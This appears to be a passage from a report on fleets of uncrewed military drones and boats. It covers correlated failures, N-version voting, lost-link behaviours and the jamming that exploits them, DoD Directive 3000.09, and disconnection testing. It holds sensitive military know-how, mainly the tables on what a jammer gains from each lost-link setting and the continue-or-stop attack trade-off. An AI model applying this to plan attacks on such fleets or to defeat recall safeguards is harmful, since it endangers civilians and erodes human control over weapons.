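For example, two ship detectors might each never fail on 99 per cent of pictures but fail a tenth of the time on the other 1 per cent, which have low sun on the water. Each would then fail on 0.1 per cent of all pictures. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one picture in a million, but the model gives one in 10,000. If the first fails, the picture is almost certainly a hard one, so the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing too. An enemy who knew about this weakness could attack when the sun was low and every picture would be hard.

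The same experiment also supplies a defence of diversity. The published counts are enough to work out how an average pair or trio of the 27 programs would have done:

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests if independent | Failures per million tests in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

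A majority vote among three versions would have cut failures to about a nineteenth of the average for a single version. That is a much smaller reduction than if the versions had failed independently, but few other changes to a program would achieve as much. The joint failures of an average pair correspond to a beta factor of about 0.02, which is good even by the standards of industrial electronics. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one bad program caused half of all the failures and the vote mostly masks its errors. Voting would not improve on any of the six faultless versions.

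In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Doug Miller showed that requiring teams to use different methods can reduce simultaneous failures more than just keeping the teams separate. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be small or even negative. For example, a camera has trouble with glare and a radar with clutter from waves, so detectors built on them could fail at different times.

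Even so, using different sensors does not guarantee that they fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example from BMW's work on self-driving cars. A camera, a lidar and a radar miss none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect someone. If the sensors' misses are independent, the car fails to brake for about one pedestrian in 90,000, and engineers can establish this with a hundredth of the data they would need if they tested the whole car. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 stepped out from behind a van that hid them from all three sensors, the failure rate would be ten times as high, and nine in ten samples of 1,000 pedestrians would contain no such case. The paper uses the independence assumption only for a first estimate and treats dependence separately.

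Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the highest levels of reliability. A system with a failure rate of one in a billion hours, for instance, would run for more than 100,000 years on average before failing once.

Cost was long the main objection to writing several versions of the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this again because language models have made the versions cheap to write. Since different language models often make the same mistakes, a fleet owner should measure how often these versions fail together before treating them as independent.

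### What a machine does when its link goes silent

Diversity and redundancy reduce the number of lost links but do not eliminate them. A machine that loses its link follows its lost-link behaviour. The designer has four basic options for this behaviour, and an adversary can exploit each in a different way by jamming the link.

| Behaviour | When it suits | What a jammer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The machine is valuable and the mission can wait | Turns the fleet back without firing a shot |
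| Wait | Interruptions are short | Holds the machines still while they use up fuel and make easy targets |
| Shut down | A moving machine could hurt someone | Takes the machine out of action and may be able to capture it |
| Continue | The plan is still sound without new orders | Little, but operators can no longer correct a mistake |

The boats that went adrift off California in August 2025 had apparently stopped and waited. That was sensible in a test near a friendly coast, but near an enemy it could mean losing the boats. Panter and Falcone warn that an enemy who captures a vessel could also use it to get into the fleet's networks.

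The timer matters as much as the behaviour it triggers. Suppose jamming covers a strip of sea 20 km wide, which a boat travelling at 40 km/h would cross in half an hour. A boat that turns back after five minutes without contact gets a little over 3 km into the strip. It then comes out, regains its link, receives the order to go in again and repeats this until it runs low on fuel. With a 45-minute timer it would reach the other side, but a boat with a broken antenna would also carry on for 45 minutes before it was due to turn back.

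Identical settings can become a common-mode failure. If 24 boats lose their link together and all return to one pier where a crew needs ten minutes for each, the last boat waits almost four hours. If 24 quadcopters arrive together with five minutes of battery left and the landing pad takes one a minute, most will crash. Different lost-link timers and several landing places avoid this and cost almost nothing.

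### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy narrows the choice for armed machines. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not stop a survey boat from carrying on without a link. A weapon has to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. When jamming blocks that input, the weapon has to end the attack.

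In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets after losing their link unless an operator had already chosen those targets. The 2023 edition replaced that text, but its definitions lead to much the same result. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or groups of targets selected by an operator, so a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous. Apart from certain defensive and non-lethal systems, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before fielding.

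The policy therefore allows some attacks without a communications link. A semi-autonomous weapon may finish an attack on a target that its operator has chosen, and an autonomous one may do more if approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive lets officials waive the senior review in some cases and leaves important terms ambiguous. The central term is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive requires. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats have described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

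The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no revision seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 edition is apparently still in force. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises two instructions in the memorandum that bear on lost links. Autonomous weapons must respect the chain of command, and contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. The government evidently wants to keep the ability to stop a weapon and deny that ability to suppliers.

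### Harder to disable, harder to recall

A weapon that needs no communications link is harder for an enemy to disable, but harder for its own commanders to call back. Better radios cannot entirely remove this conflict, because jamming that blocks an order to attack also blocks an order to stop.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a force launches 100 attack drones at 100 targets, and jamming then cuts the link to 60 of the drones. After launch, five of the targets turn out to be wrong, for instance because civilians have arrived, and commanders notice all five in time.

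| Rule when the link fails | Correct targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 95 | 3 |
| Stop | 38 | 0 |

Continuing produces 57 more correct hits and three wrong ones, a ratio of 19 to one. Heavier jamming increases both numbers but leaves the ratio unchanged, because the ratio depends only on the share of targets that turn out to be wrong. People who disagree about the rule may therefore disagree about that share, or about how many missed targets they would accept to spare one family.

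Supporters of more onboard autonomy begin with the problem of jamming. The usual military case, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or blocked and other systems might not work. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, pilots chose the targets, but the drones that struck Russian airfields could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, Just Security reports. A recall channel is also a shared dependency, because an enemy who learned to imitate it could stop every weapon in the fleet with one message.

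People who want to keep a human link worry about what happens after launch. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a drone spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original order covers searching for each one. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) presents a scenario in which two attack drones from different makers approach the same vehicle under jamming. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly troop carrier, and nobody can decide between them. Using two different models is useful because they may disagree, but a disagreement helps only if someone can resolve it or there is a rule for what to do, such as holding fire.

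Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with similar concerns a week after the memorandum. He warned that a revision that weakened the safeguards "risks friendly fire and civilian harm", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argued for building human control into the weapons themselves because definitions alone would not provide it.

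The calculation above also treats the five wrong targets as separate accidents, so it leaves out the danger most relevant to common-mode failures, which is an error shared across the fleet. If all 100 drones carried the same faulty target file, all 100 attacks would be wrong, and under the rule to continue, operators could not call off 60 of them. Although the link allows one outage to stop the whole fleet, it also lets operators stop the fleet when the weapons share an error. This is a strong reason to keep some link to armed machines, even a slow one.

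Designers can reduce the conflict by storing some of the commander's limits on board. They can program a weapon to stop when it reaches a time limit or a boundary, which it can do with a clock and a position but no radio. They can also program a drone that loses its link to keep searching and recording but not to fire. Some makers already restrict a weapon to less than it can technically do. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly complete an attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Such a restriction is partly procedural, so a force under pressure could lift it quickly.

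Short time limits work best. At 185 km/h, a drone with a 30-minute limit can travel more than 90 km after its last contact. The situation can also change a good deal in 20 minutes, as the example of the scattered tanks illustrates.

### Testing by disconnection

Switching the services off is the only convincing way to test these plans. Gorman and Payne list the loss of communications or GPS among the conditions in which an autonomous ship should normally be able to operate, and they recommend assessing combinations of such conditions too. A fleet with six outside services would need a manageable 21 tests, six that disconnect one service and 15 that disconnect a pair. Each test should affect every boat at once and last longer than the boats' reserves, including the time the radios' clocks can stay accurate enough on their own.

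Published results for whole fleets are scarce. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2019 that drones in its CODE programme had continued their mission in Arizona when communications were degraded or denied. More recently, Saronic tested its boats under a simulated loss of communications. Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in success, and neither gives a failure rate. Since 2022, Norwegian authorities have held an open event called Jammertest, where they jam satellite navigation around a village on the island of Andøya so that companies and researchers can test their equipment. It is a good model for a shared test, although it concentrates on navigation. The most informative disconnection of a drone fleet so far may be the unplanned Starlink outage that halted the Navy's test.

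A few successful tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If 24 boats all pass one disconnection, the crew has tested 24 antennas but has tested the shared cause only once. After 20 disconnections without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent takes 59 disconnections without a failure. The crew also needs a separate safety radio that can stop the engines, and must make sure that the boats cannot use it for anything else during the test.

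Such programmes take time, and the Pentagon wants to move quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planned command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027 and "rapidly build and sustain" low-cost uncrewed systems. Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new directive compressed testing. A short disconnection test for every new batch would be a reasonable compromise, since switching off a router for an afternoon delays delivery much less than a full evaluation does.

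### What a second link costs

The amount of protection worth buying depends on the machine's price. The table is based on a hypothetical second satellite link that costs $3,000, weighs 3 kg and draws 50 watts. The attack drone's price is the reported price of the LUCAS, and all other figures are illustrative.

| | Quadcopter, $2,000 | Attack drone, $35,000 | Drone boat, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
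| Added price | 150% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Weight | More than it can lift | Less fuel or a smaller warhead | Hardly noticeable |
| Power | Cuts a 30-minute flight to about 24 minutes | Small beside the engine | About 0.4 litres of diesel a day |
| Chance of losing a network above which the link pays | Never pays | 9% | 0.3% |

The last row comes from comparing what the same money buys. Let r be the price of the second link as a fraction of the price of a one-link machine, and let a be the chance that a network is down when the mission needs it. A budget that buys N machines with one link buys N/(1 + r) machines with two. On average, N(1 − a) of the one-link machines stay in contact, compared with N(1 − a²)/(1 + r) of the two-link machines. The two-link fleet keeps more machines in contact when a is greater than r.

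At the peacetime rate of 0.1 per cent, the extra link is not worth buying on this measure, even for the boat. In a war, jamming or a provider's restrictions could easily push a above 0.3 per cent. A navy that needs 20 of its 24 boats has a further reason to buy the link, because the average does not show the days when the whole fleet is out of contact. Whether the link is worth buying for the attack drone depends on how much disruption the buyer expects in a war.

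For the quadcopter, protecting the fleet makes more sense than protecting the individual machine. A unit can buy half its drones with one type of radio and half with another, vary their timers, and keep spares. None of this adds weight to the drones, but the unit has to stock two sets of parts and train its crews on both.

The same approach also avoids delaying deliveries. If a factory makes 200 drones a month and a second radio needs three months of testing, waiting for that radio would hold up 600 drones. The unit could instead accept those 600 with the existing radio and fit the new one to later batches, which would give it a fleet split between two radios.
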